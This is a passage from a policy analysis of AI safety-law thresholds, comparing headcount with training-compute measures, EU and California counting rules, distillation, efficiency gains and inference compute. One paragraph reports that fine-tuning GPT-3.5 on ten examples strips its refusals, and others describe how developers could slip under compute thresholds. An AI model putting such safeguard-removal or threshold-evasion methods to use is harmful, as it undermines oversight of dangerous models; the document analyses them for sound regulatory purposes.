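For that money, DeepSeek built V3, a model close to the best American ones of the previous spring. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, scored V3 at 94.1 on a composite of four tests, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. An even smaller team built Arcee's Trinity Large, which dates from January 2026. TechCrunch reported that about 30 people spent six months on it and the smaller Trinity models, using $20 million of the roughly $50 million Arcee had raised. Both companies developed all of their models' abilities themselves, apart from whatever the models picked up from model-written text in their training data.

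#### Training an existing model to reason

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek made one, R1, by applying reinforcement learning to V3, and reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that this took $294,000 of chip time, about a twentieth of the cost of V3's final run. During this training, an experimental version's score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from about 16 percent to above 70 percent. V3 already had the mathematical knowledge, and the extra training taught the model to use it at length and to check its own steps.

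In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and nine colleagues, mostly at Stanford and the University of Washington, made a model called s1 at a much lower cost still. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions, each with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The run took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours, and cost perhaps $20. They also used a technique that makes the model keep reasoning when it tries to stop early.

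| Test | Qwen2.5-32B before | s1 after | OpenAI's o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 mathematics contest | 27% | 57% | 45% |
| MATH, easier competition problems | 84% | 93% | 86% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 49% | 60% | 73% |

The "before" column shows the scores of the base model, whose training Alibaba paid for. On the easier mathematics, the base model already scored 84, and s1 scored 93. The largest gain was on the contest problems, where longer reasoning helps most. s1 stayed well short of o1-preview on the science questions, which depend more on knowledge. This suggests that a small team can cheaply draw out an ability that a base model partly has, but would find it much harder to add knowledge the model lacks. These are three tests of one model, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

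The $20 figure is even more misleading than the $5.6 million, for the same reason. Appenzeller and Perault describe a similar case, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek fine-tuned on about a million samples of reasoning from its own research. They estimate that the final run cost under $1,000. That is plausible, since a million samples of 5,000 tokens each would need about 2 × 10²¹ operations, or some 600 hours on a chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second. They say that producing the samples very likely cost millions of dollars, and that all of Meta's and DeepSeek's research behind the two models probably cost closer to $1 billion.

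#### Building a product on someone else's model

In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released Composer 2, a model that writes software. Users soon noticed signs that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Cursor confirmed. A Cursor employee said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computation behind the final version and Cursor's own training for the rest. The company didn't publish the cost. Cursor had said a few months earlier that it had more than 300 staff.

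Moonshot supplied the general knowledge, language ability and considerable programming skill, and Cursor added extensive training on long coding tasks. Cursor did three quarters of the computation itself, so its work differs greatly from the ten academics' 26 minutes of fine-tuning, though both "fine-tuned an open model". The rules for counting compute would determine how much of Moonshot's computation a law attributes to Cursor.

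A team can also skip training altogether. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, written while California was considering an earlier safety bill, describes an experiment that passed each question through six openly available models, so that later ones could read the earlier answers. The combination beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model follows ordinary instructions. That test has little to do with danger, and running six models costs more than running one, but the experimenters added only software and electricity.

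#### Whether a fine-tuner adds any danger

One could argue that small teams like these should be exempt because their models inherit most of their danger. If Kimi K2.5 can help with a cyberattack, it could do so before Cursor modified it, so it makes more sense to put the safety duty on Moonshot. This is probably right for most fine-tuned products. A customer-service bot built on an open-weight model is no more dangerous than the original model, which anyone can already download.

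A fine-tuner can remove the safeguards that the original developer put in. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten hand-written examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, was enough to make it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Fine-tuning can also improve a particular ability, as it did for s1 in mathematics, and there is no obvious reason why hacking should be different. A few people can make either change, so headcount cannot identify the teams that have done so.

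### The dispute over distillation

If Chinese developers owe their progress mainly to copying American models, their small staffs are weaker evidence of what a small staff can do on its own. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that, according to one unnamed American official, Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap is narrowing. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Distillation is a standard technique, as Chinese officials have reportedly said in its defense, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build a competitor.

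Anthropic has published the most specific figures. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that, according to the company's October prospectus, between 5 and 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers who were breaking its rules, and that some outside experts believe much of this was distillation. If the share was the same in the first half of the year, these customers accounted for between $0.8 billion and $1.1 billion in revenue over those six months. The prospectus figure covers every kind of rule-breaking, so it is only a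 loose upper bound on revenue from distillation.

These quantities are small compared with the data used to train a modern model. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be 17 billion tokens. Moonshot trained the first version of Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion, roughly 900 times as many. Distillation on this scale could not have supplied the base model's general knowledge, but it could have supplied much of what the model learned later, since s1 doubled its contest score with a thousand examples. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are likewise far too few to supply general knowledge but enough to be useful in later training.

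The short lag behind American models doesn't settle the argument. Distillation would produce a lag of a few months because a distilled model can't exist until its teacher does, but so would the ordinary spread of published methods and of engineers who know them. On current evidence, "one factor among several" looks closer to the truth for the base models, while the American official may well be right about reasoning and long coding tasks.

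Anthropic can close fraudulent accounts, and if it and its competitors did so thoroughly, a developer that relied mainly on distillation would fall further behind. Closing accounts would not stop anyone from distilling an open-weight model, because people can run it without an account.

### What a larger staff is good for

Headcount does measure how easily a company can afford a fixed compliance cost, which matters for safety law. Good figures for such costs are scarce, partly because the state acts are new. Appenzeller and Perault warn that small developers would have to divert money from their products to lawyers and accountants, but don't say how much.

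In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of a related duty. The AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. For a company without one, they estimated that setting it up would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year. The table divides the upper estimate and the hypothetical $2 million a year for frontier duties among the employees of three imaginary companies.

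| Cost per employee | 20 staff | 200 staff | 5,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU quality system, first year (€401,400) | €20,070 | €2,007 | €80 |
| EU quality system, each later year (€71,400) | €3,570 | €357 | €14 |
| Hypothetical frontier duties, each year ($2 million) | $100,000 | $10,000 | $400 |

If each employee costs $500,000, the frontier duties would add 20 percent to the payroll of the smallest company, 2 percent to that of the middle one and less than a tenth of a percent to that of the largest. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because a laboratory with 5,000 people releases more models and has more to test, which raises some of its costs, and because the Commission's study predates the act's simplified documentation for small firms. But no plausible correction would make the burden equal.

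Meeting safety obligations takes staff as well as money. Guarding a model's weights against theft requires someone on duty at all hours. One security post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 full-time jobs, or about five people after holidays and illness. Five people are 25 percent of a 20-person laboratory, 2.5 percent of a 200-person one and 0.1 percent of Anthropic. A laboratory would also need people to test the model for dangerous abilities, preferably not those who trained it, and someone to send New York an incident report within 72 hours.

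A small laboratory may be more dangerous than a large one with the same strong model, because it has fewer people to protect the weights and notice when something goes wrong. However, each additional employee could also leak or steal the weights, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. An exemption for small staffs assumes that danger falls with headcount, but there is little reason to think it does for a given model.

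Headcount measures a company's capacity to comply, and people often mistake it for a measure of hazard. The two go together in a factory, but an AI developer with few employees can still be hazardous, so a government can address capacity and hazard separately. If a 20-person laboratory can't afford $2 million a year for duties that prevent more harm than they cost, the public would still benefit overall by paying for its audit. The EU offers modest relief of this kind by setting a lower cap on fines for small firms while leaving their duties in place.

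## How a training-compute threshold is counted and whom it covers

An employer can get its headcount from the payroll, but no comparable record exists for training compute, so a developer has to calculate it, either from the chips it ran or from the size of the model and its data. The total also depends on which work the law includes, and the European Union, California and researchers differ on this.

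### Two ways to calculate the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the length of training in seconds, *H* is a chip's rated top speed in FLOP per second, and *U* is its utilisation, the share of that speed it achieves on average. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so utilisation is usually well below 1.

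A cluster of 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40 percent utilisation, performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and the American threshold of 10²⁶ in about 290 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its V3 model, the shorter run would cost about $14 million and the longer one about $139 million. At 30 percent utilisation, the same chips would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁵.

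The other method needs no information about chips. For a "dense" model, which uses all of its parameters on every token, the formula is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

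Because DeepSeek's V3 is not dense, it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on about 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. With all 671 billion, it gives 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. The hardware method supports the lower figure. V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would come to about 10²⁵ operations if every chip had run at a full 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 3.3 × 10²⁴ implies a utilisation of about 33 percent, not far from the 40 percent in the example above.

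The European Commission also uses a much lower line, 10²³ FLOP, to decide whether a model is "general-purpose" at all (Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News*, 2026, gives the same figure). A model above this line normally counts if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its provider has lighter duties such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. Among the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens falls below the line at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while one with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens exceeds it at 1.3 × 10²³. The criterion is only indicative. A system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP.

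A provider may estimate training compute by any method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the systemic-risk line, without breaking the accuracy rule. Providers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10²⁵. A provider that expects to stay below that line must keep checking its total for as long as it works on the model.

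### What goes into the total

Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90 percent of a project's costs come before the final run. If the same were true of computation, a developer whose final run used 2 × 10²⁵ operations could have used up to 2 × 10²⁶ on the whole project. That total would be above the American threshold if the whole project counted, but the developer would be below it if only the final run did.

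Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training, the large run that builds a model's general abilities. They recommend a method from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that the Forum's approach creates loopholes by letting a developer leave out discarded branches of its work. They would count nearly all the compute a developer uses on a project. The Commission's position is between the two, and California's statute is too brief to settle several of the cases.

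| Computation | EU guidelines | California SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs and experiments | Left out if their only result is what people learned | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Synthetic data (training data that a model generated) | Counted, including discarded samples, unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Counted, unless it came free from someone else |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counted | Counted | Counted |
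| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | Left out | Not mentioned | Counted, unless the teacher is someone else's open model |
| Merging several models | The runs behind all of them | Not mentioned by name | Counted, unless they are other people's open models |
| Testing a model for dangers | Left out | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Training a model to refuse criminal requests | Counted, because it changes the weights | Counted as fine-tuning | Left out, with a written justification |

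Counting experiments can make the total several times larger. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model with different settings, using 4 × 10²⁴ operations on each, and releases the best. If the other four are excluded as experiments, the total is 4 × 10²⁴. Under Casper and colleagues' proposed rule, all five count and the total is 2 × 10²⁵, twice the EU threshold. A regulator would have trouble proving that the developer gained anything from the four discarded versions beyond lessons.

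Generating synthetic data can also take more computation than training on it. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, about two operations per parameter, while training on a token takes about six. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, and the Commission says all 100 should count. If the generating model is as large as the new one, each token kept takes about 20 operations per parameter to produce and six to train on, so a developer that ignored generation would report less than a quarter of the total for that stage.

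The Commission and Casper and colleagues differ most on distillation. The Commission counts the computation used to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the teacher model. A developer can therefore put most of its computation into a teacher and release a model that stays below the threshold. Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek's V3 as their example, because its reported cost of under $6 million left out the reasoning model R1, which they describe as V3's teacher. But DeepSeek built the published R1 on V3, so the teacher must have been an earlier version. Nobody outside the company knows what that version cost, so the example doesn't show how large the loophole is.

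Heim and Koessler gave three reasons for leaving fine-tuning and reinforcement learning out of the count. Researchers had measured how performance improves with pre-training compute, not with the cumulative total. Later training usually used about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew, apart from one small robotics model. And developers fine-tune the same model many times, so they would have to keep updating the measurement. The second reason is now weaker. About three quarters of the compute behind Cursor's Composer 2 was used after the base model was trained, so a rule that counted only pre-training would miss most of the compute for some models.

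Because later training counts toward the total, a model can cross the threshold even if no single run exceeds it. If a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning with each update, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ after one update and 1.1 × 10²⁶ after two. Under California's rule, the second update makes the company a frontier developer, though that update used only a fifth of the threshold amount.

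Merging two models by averaging their weights takes almost no computation, but the Commission counts the training compute of both toward the merged model. If each model was trained with 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the merged model's total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the Commission would presume that it poses a systemic risk even if it were no better than the original two.

Training a model to refuse criminal requests uses computation without making the model more capable, so counting it toward the threshold slightly penalises a developer for being careful. Casper and colleagues would exempt such work, but they warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer relabels ordinary improvement as safety work. They would require an itemised, auditable report that justifies every exemption and estimate. The Commission requires less, asking a provider that notifies it to give the total to two significant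 figures and describe how it arrived at the number.

### When another firm modifies the model

The EU treats a firm that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. The Commission chose a proportion rather than a fixed number because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. The firm has to document only its own changes, but if the original model was a systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to be one too, and the firm takes on the full set of safety duties.

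The s1 reasoning model falls far short of that. Modifying the base model to make s1 took about seven chip-hours, or at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations on chips that run at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The base model had about 32 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on about 18 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The modification therefore used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the base model.

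A modifier that doesn't know how much compute the original model took, and can't estimate it, uses a limit of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ if it isn't. On chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, reaching the higher limit takes about 2.3 million chip-hours, which cost $4.6 million at $2 an hour. Reaching the lower one takes about 23,000 chip-hours, or $46,000. A modifier usually benefits from finding out the real figure. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, for example, knowing this raises the limit from 3.3 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

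The rule is meant for cases like Cursor's Composer 2. Suppose Moonshot used 3 × 10²⁴ operations on the base model, roughly what the formula gives for the first Kimi K2. If that was a quarter of the total, Cursor added 9 × 10²⁴, three times the original and far above the one-third threshold, so Cursor would be the provider. On a natural reading of the guidelines, Cursor would also have to count Moonshot's computation because it started from Moonshot's weights, and the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ would be over the systemic-risk threshold. Casper and colleagues would exclude an open model that a developer got free from someone else, because its history is often impossible to trace and anybody can already use it. By their count, Cursor's total would be 9 × 10²⁴, just under the systemic-risk threshold.

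Neither total comes near California's 10²⁶. For a larger base model, whether SB 53 covers those who modify it would depend on how two provisions fit together. The compute total includes later modifications, but a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power to train the model. Together, the provisions suggest that ten people who spend $20 fine-tuning a model of 2 × 10²⁶ operations are not frontier developers, since they did not use the threshold amount themselves. A company that added 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would be one. It is unclear whether a company that added 6 × 10²⁵ to an open model of the same size would be.

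SB 1047, which California's legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. That number is close to a third of the 10²⁶ threshold, but it did not vary with the size of the original model.

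A rule that counts each modifier's compute separately can be avoided through a chain of modifications. If three firms in turn each add 30 percent to the computation behind the model they receive, the total rises by a factor of 1.3³, or about 2.2, though no firm has added more than a third. Casper and colleagues would treat firms that collaborate formally as one developer, which would stop a planned chain but not firms that build on each other's open releases without any agreement. They also propose counting the compute behind open models that the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months, so that a company cannot publish a half-finished model and then leave its compute out of the total.

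### The case for compute, and what headcount shares of it

Heim and Koessler call training compute the most suitable metric available for a first screening of models. The Institute for Law & AI's article reaches a similar view. Both argue that developers can estimate compute before training, that outsiders can check it afterwards, and that a high threshold would leave out small companies and academics. Both support using it only to identify models for closer scrutiny, not to decide which safety measures a model needs.

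Headcount is as easy to know in advance as training compute, and payroll filings make it easier to check. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but not how fully the customer used them or for what. In the example of 10,000 chips and 29 days, its records would show only that the customer used at most 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

Outside researchers have even less information. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI looks for models that score at least as well as the weakest model known to have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, then estimates whether those models also exceeded that amount. The law uses compute as a proxy for capability, while this method uses capability to estimate likely compute, so both will be misleading when a model's capability doesn't match its training compute.

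A compute threshold exempts developers with small budgets, while a headcount threshold exempts those with few staff. In the example above, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million and one of 10²⁶ about $139 million, so a hypothetical $2 million in yearly compliance costs would equal 14 percent of the cost of the smaller run and 1.4 percent of the larger. Arcee, with about 30 staff and roughly $50 million raised, could have paid for a run over the EU compute threshold, but a 50-person threshold would have exempted it. The EU uses both measures for different purposes, and its Digital Omnibus reliefs for small mid-caps have applied since 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

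Heim and Koessler claim that developers cannot easily get round a compute threshold. A developer that cuts its training run to stay below the line generally ends up with a weaker, less dangerous model, so avoiding the threshold still partly serves the law's purpose. Headcount lacks this advantage, because a laboratory that stops at 49 employees and hires contractors still has the same model. The advantage of compute depends on the counting rules, because a developer that moves computation into a category the law leaves out keeps its capable model and escapes the duties.

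### How many models a fixed line will cover

According to the Institute for Law & AI's article, only two models had been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had when the article was written. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Extrapolating from its database of notable models, Epoch expects about 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

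Another forecast uses the same database but models how training compute will be spread across each year's releases, then counts the models above each threshold. Its 90 percent ranges for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. The two forecasts roughly agree. If Epoch's count grows at a steady rate from 30 to 200, it reaches about 106 at the start of 2029, which is inside the other forecast's range. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because both forecasts rely on the same data.

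Both could be too high or too low. Epoch counts only notable, publicly announced models that involved a new training run, and for thresholds far below the frontier the true number could easily be four times higher. Extrapolation also assumes that developers will keep making their training runs larger. According to Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations.

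The number of models also affects the regulator's workload. The Commission gained the power to demand access to models and impose fines on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If the unit did not grow, 103 to 306 models would mean three to nine for each staff member. The state laws put most duties on developers rather than on individual models, and one company may have several models above the line, so state regulators' workload should grow more slowly than the model count.

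### A line that moves with the largest run

A law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date, instead of fixing a number of operations. The second forecast gives a median of 14 to 16 models a year above such a relative threshold from 2025 to 2028. This yearly figure is not directly comparable with the 103 to 306, which is a cumulative total, but the number of newly covered models also grows each year under the fixed threshold and does not under the relative one.

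Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁶ operations and that this figure quadruples each year, about the rate Heim and Koessler report for the period since 2010. A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations at first covers models down to a tenth of the largest run. After three years it covers models down to a 640th, and there are many more models at that level than at a tenth. A relative threshold stays at a tenth of the largest run, so if smaller developers' runs grow at about the same pace as the largest, the number of models above it hardly changes.

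A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would keep the number of covered models fairly steady, which suits a regulator with a fixed staff, but a model does not become safer when a rival trains a larger one. If the largest run is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁵ and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ is covered. When another developer finishes a run of 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 10²⁶ and the same model is no longer covered, though its abilities have not changed. The rule is also harder to plan for, since a developer would need to know the size of a competitor's largest run, which the competitor may not publish.

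It is also unclear whether a fixed threshold should be raised or lowered. Heim and Koessler point out that more efficient training is a reason to lower it, while better evidence that covered models are safe would be a reason to raise it. A growing number of poorly funded developers above the threshold would also be a reason to raise it.

### Contesting the European presumption

EU law uses its fixed compute threshold to apply a relative standard. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations matches the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects those capabilities to rise, so a provider can argue that its model has crossed the threshold but is no longer among the most advanced.

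The provider argues against the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It should include actual or forecast test results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the number of parameters, the training methods and the tools the model will use. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safeguards don't help its argument, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The Commission also takes into account how far the model exceeds the threshold.

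A provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its argument. Before refusing, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and hears its response. If it refuses, the duties count from the day the model met the condition. If it accepts, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

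A developer whose new model took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would seem to have a good case, since that is less than a sixth of the 10²⁶ that Grok 3 passed in early 2025. It would still have to show weak test results, because a more efficiently trained model of that size might match the leading models. The European Commission's FAQ explains the procedure but names no provider that has used it. The Commission must protect trade secrets in providers' submissions, so a provider could try the procedure without the public learning of it.

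## Why training compute and capability come apart

Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in capability. The link between training compute and capability has also weakened since legislators first wrote compute thresholds. Developers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. They add capabilities after the main training run and let finished models compute for longer on each question. They also start from models that others have already trained.

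### The same ability for less compute

Every year, better architectures, cleaner data and better training recipes reduce the compute needed for a given ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models and tests on a single scale so they could compare models that had not been run on the same tests. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

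If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a capability that needs *C*₀ operations today will need this many after *t* years:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

The requirement falls to a tenth when *g*ᵗ = 10, so *t* = ln 10 / ln *g*. With *g* = 6, this takes 2.303 / 1.792 = 1.29 years, about 15 months. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations in December 2026 would need 10²⁵ by about March 2028, so its compute requirement would drop from the American threshold to the European one. With *g* = 3, the same drop takes about 25 months, until January 2029.

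The table also gives the cost of the run, using the earlier assumptions of $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation.

| Time from now | Operations needed at sixfold a year | Cost | Operations needed at threefold a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | $139m | 10²⁶ | $139m |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $23m | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $46m |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $3.9m | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $15m |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ | $0.6m | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $5.1m |

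Arcee spent $20 million on its Trinity models. The same amount would pay for the final training run of today's 10²⁶ model about 13 months from now at the faster rate, or 21 months from now at the slower one.

The slower rate is close to an older estimate. In 2024, Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Their margin of error put the halving time between five and fourteen months, so a tenfold drop could take 17 to 47 months. The newer figure comes from test scores, which also rise when a developer distils a stronger model or adds reinforcement learning, so part of the sixfold gain may not come from better training in the narrow sense.

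Both estimates may be too low. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger runs could explain some of the speedup.

A fixed threshold therefore becomes worse in two ways. As budgets grow, more models of ordinary ability cross 10²⁶ operations and become subject to the obligations. Better training methods also make the strongest exempt model more capable. After three years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, a model just under the threshold would match one trained with about 2 × 10²⁸ operations using today's methods, if the gains carry over to runs of that size.

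### Reinforcement learning

The state laws and the EU guidelines both count reinforcement learning toward the compute total, but an operation used for reinforcement learning can add much more ability than one used for pre-training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning more than quadrupled an experimental model's score on a mathematics contest, at about a twentieth of the cost of V3's final run. If the operations were in the same proportion, they raised the total only from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to about 3.5 × 10²⁴, which would not cross any threshold.

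In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Their base models predicted unseen text about equally well, but the finished models had capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 on what appears to be the same index.

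Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and noted that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. But it dates the acceleration to April 2024, and OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until that September. A separate measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, began growing faster in October 2024, closer to that release.

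These results are a problem for Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training. Lorica reports Anthropic's objection that a limit on pre-training would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A threshold on total compute reduces this incentive, but an operation that teaches a model to plan a long cyberattack still counts the same as one that teaches it French spelling.

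### Computation spent while the model answers

Inference is the computation a trained model performs to answer a question. A model can often do better with more inference, either by writing out longer reasoning or by making many attempts and keeping the best.

Repeated attempts are especially useful when the user can tell which one worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

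1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that writes a working software exploit 1 percent of the time looks nearly harmless in a single trial. Over 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.3 percent. The true figure would be lower, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Repetition helps much less with pathogen design, because testing a design takes a laboratory, while an attacker can test an exploit in seconds by running it.

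If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, 500 attempts take about 10¹⁸ operations. That is a ten-millionth of the EU threshold and costs about $1.40 at the same chip prices.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared how compute regimes treat inference and found that none attaches a duty to it. The comparison covers the EU act, the revoked American executive order and a British code that is not law, but leaves out the three American state acts. Those acts also attach no duty to inference. The definition of a frontier model reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* does not mention it.

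Once a model crosses the training compute threshold, developers in California must report serious incidents during its use, and large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from using it internally. But extra inference can never bring a model over the threshold. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses repeated sampling and longer reasoning. No experiment supports this illustration, and a hundredfold saving is probably optimistic for most tasks.

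Legislators could not fix this just by adding a threshold for total inference compute. Using the model described above, a chatbot that gives a billion 1,000-token answers a day would use 2 × 10²³ operations a day and reach 10²⁵ in 50 days. The attacker with 500 attempts would use 10¹⁸. Such a threshold would cover popular products but not the attacker.

Ansari instead examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and rates fifteen as having the necessary technology in commercial use, though this does not mean that a regulator could rely on them. None of the twenty was adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove any control built into the model. Cloud companies could check the identity of their customers, as some proposals require for large training runs, but a training customer reserves thousands of chips for weeks, while inference involves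 a large number of small requests. Many of these requests come from other programs, and inspecting them also means inspecting what users write.

### Abilities inherited from another model

A small team can fine-tune an open-weight model or distil a closed one, and in both cases someone else supplied most of the compute behind the result. Ansari cites a paper by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists two further methods: reusing components of existing models, and expanding a small trained network into a larger one that starts with what the smaller one learned.

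Distillation can produce a hazardous model with a low operation count, even within one company. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and keeps it internal. It then uses 10²⁵ operations to train a student on the teacher's outputs, and releases the student. The teacher makes the company a frontier developer in California. On a literal reading, the student is not a frontier model, so the company can release it without a transparency report. If the company instead sold access to the teacher and a rival distilled it through a customer account, that would not make the rival a frontier developer.

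Compression then lets a capable model run on hardware that nobody monitors. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for a good gaming graphics card. Compression usually reduces accuracy to some degree, but it adds almost nothing to the total training compute.

### Anthropic's disclosure

For most of 2026, outsiders could only guess how far these effects had gone at the frontier. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. He also wrote that many of the models had used considerably less, that public estimates of their training compute had typically been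 too high, and that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same statement on X and clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning. Totals for pre-training alone would have been much less surprising.

The models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations are not frontier models under the three state laws, however well they perform. If Anthropic has trained at least one model above that threshold, it is still a frontier developer, but it must publish transparency reports only for its frontier models, and its required safety framework applies only to those models. The EU would probably still cover many of the others, since its threshold is 10²⁵ and a model can be well above that while remaining below 10²⁶. Anthropic has itself proposed a threshold of 10²⁵.

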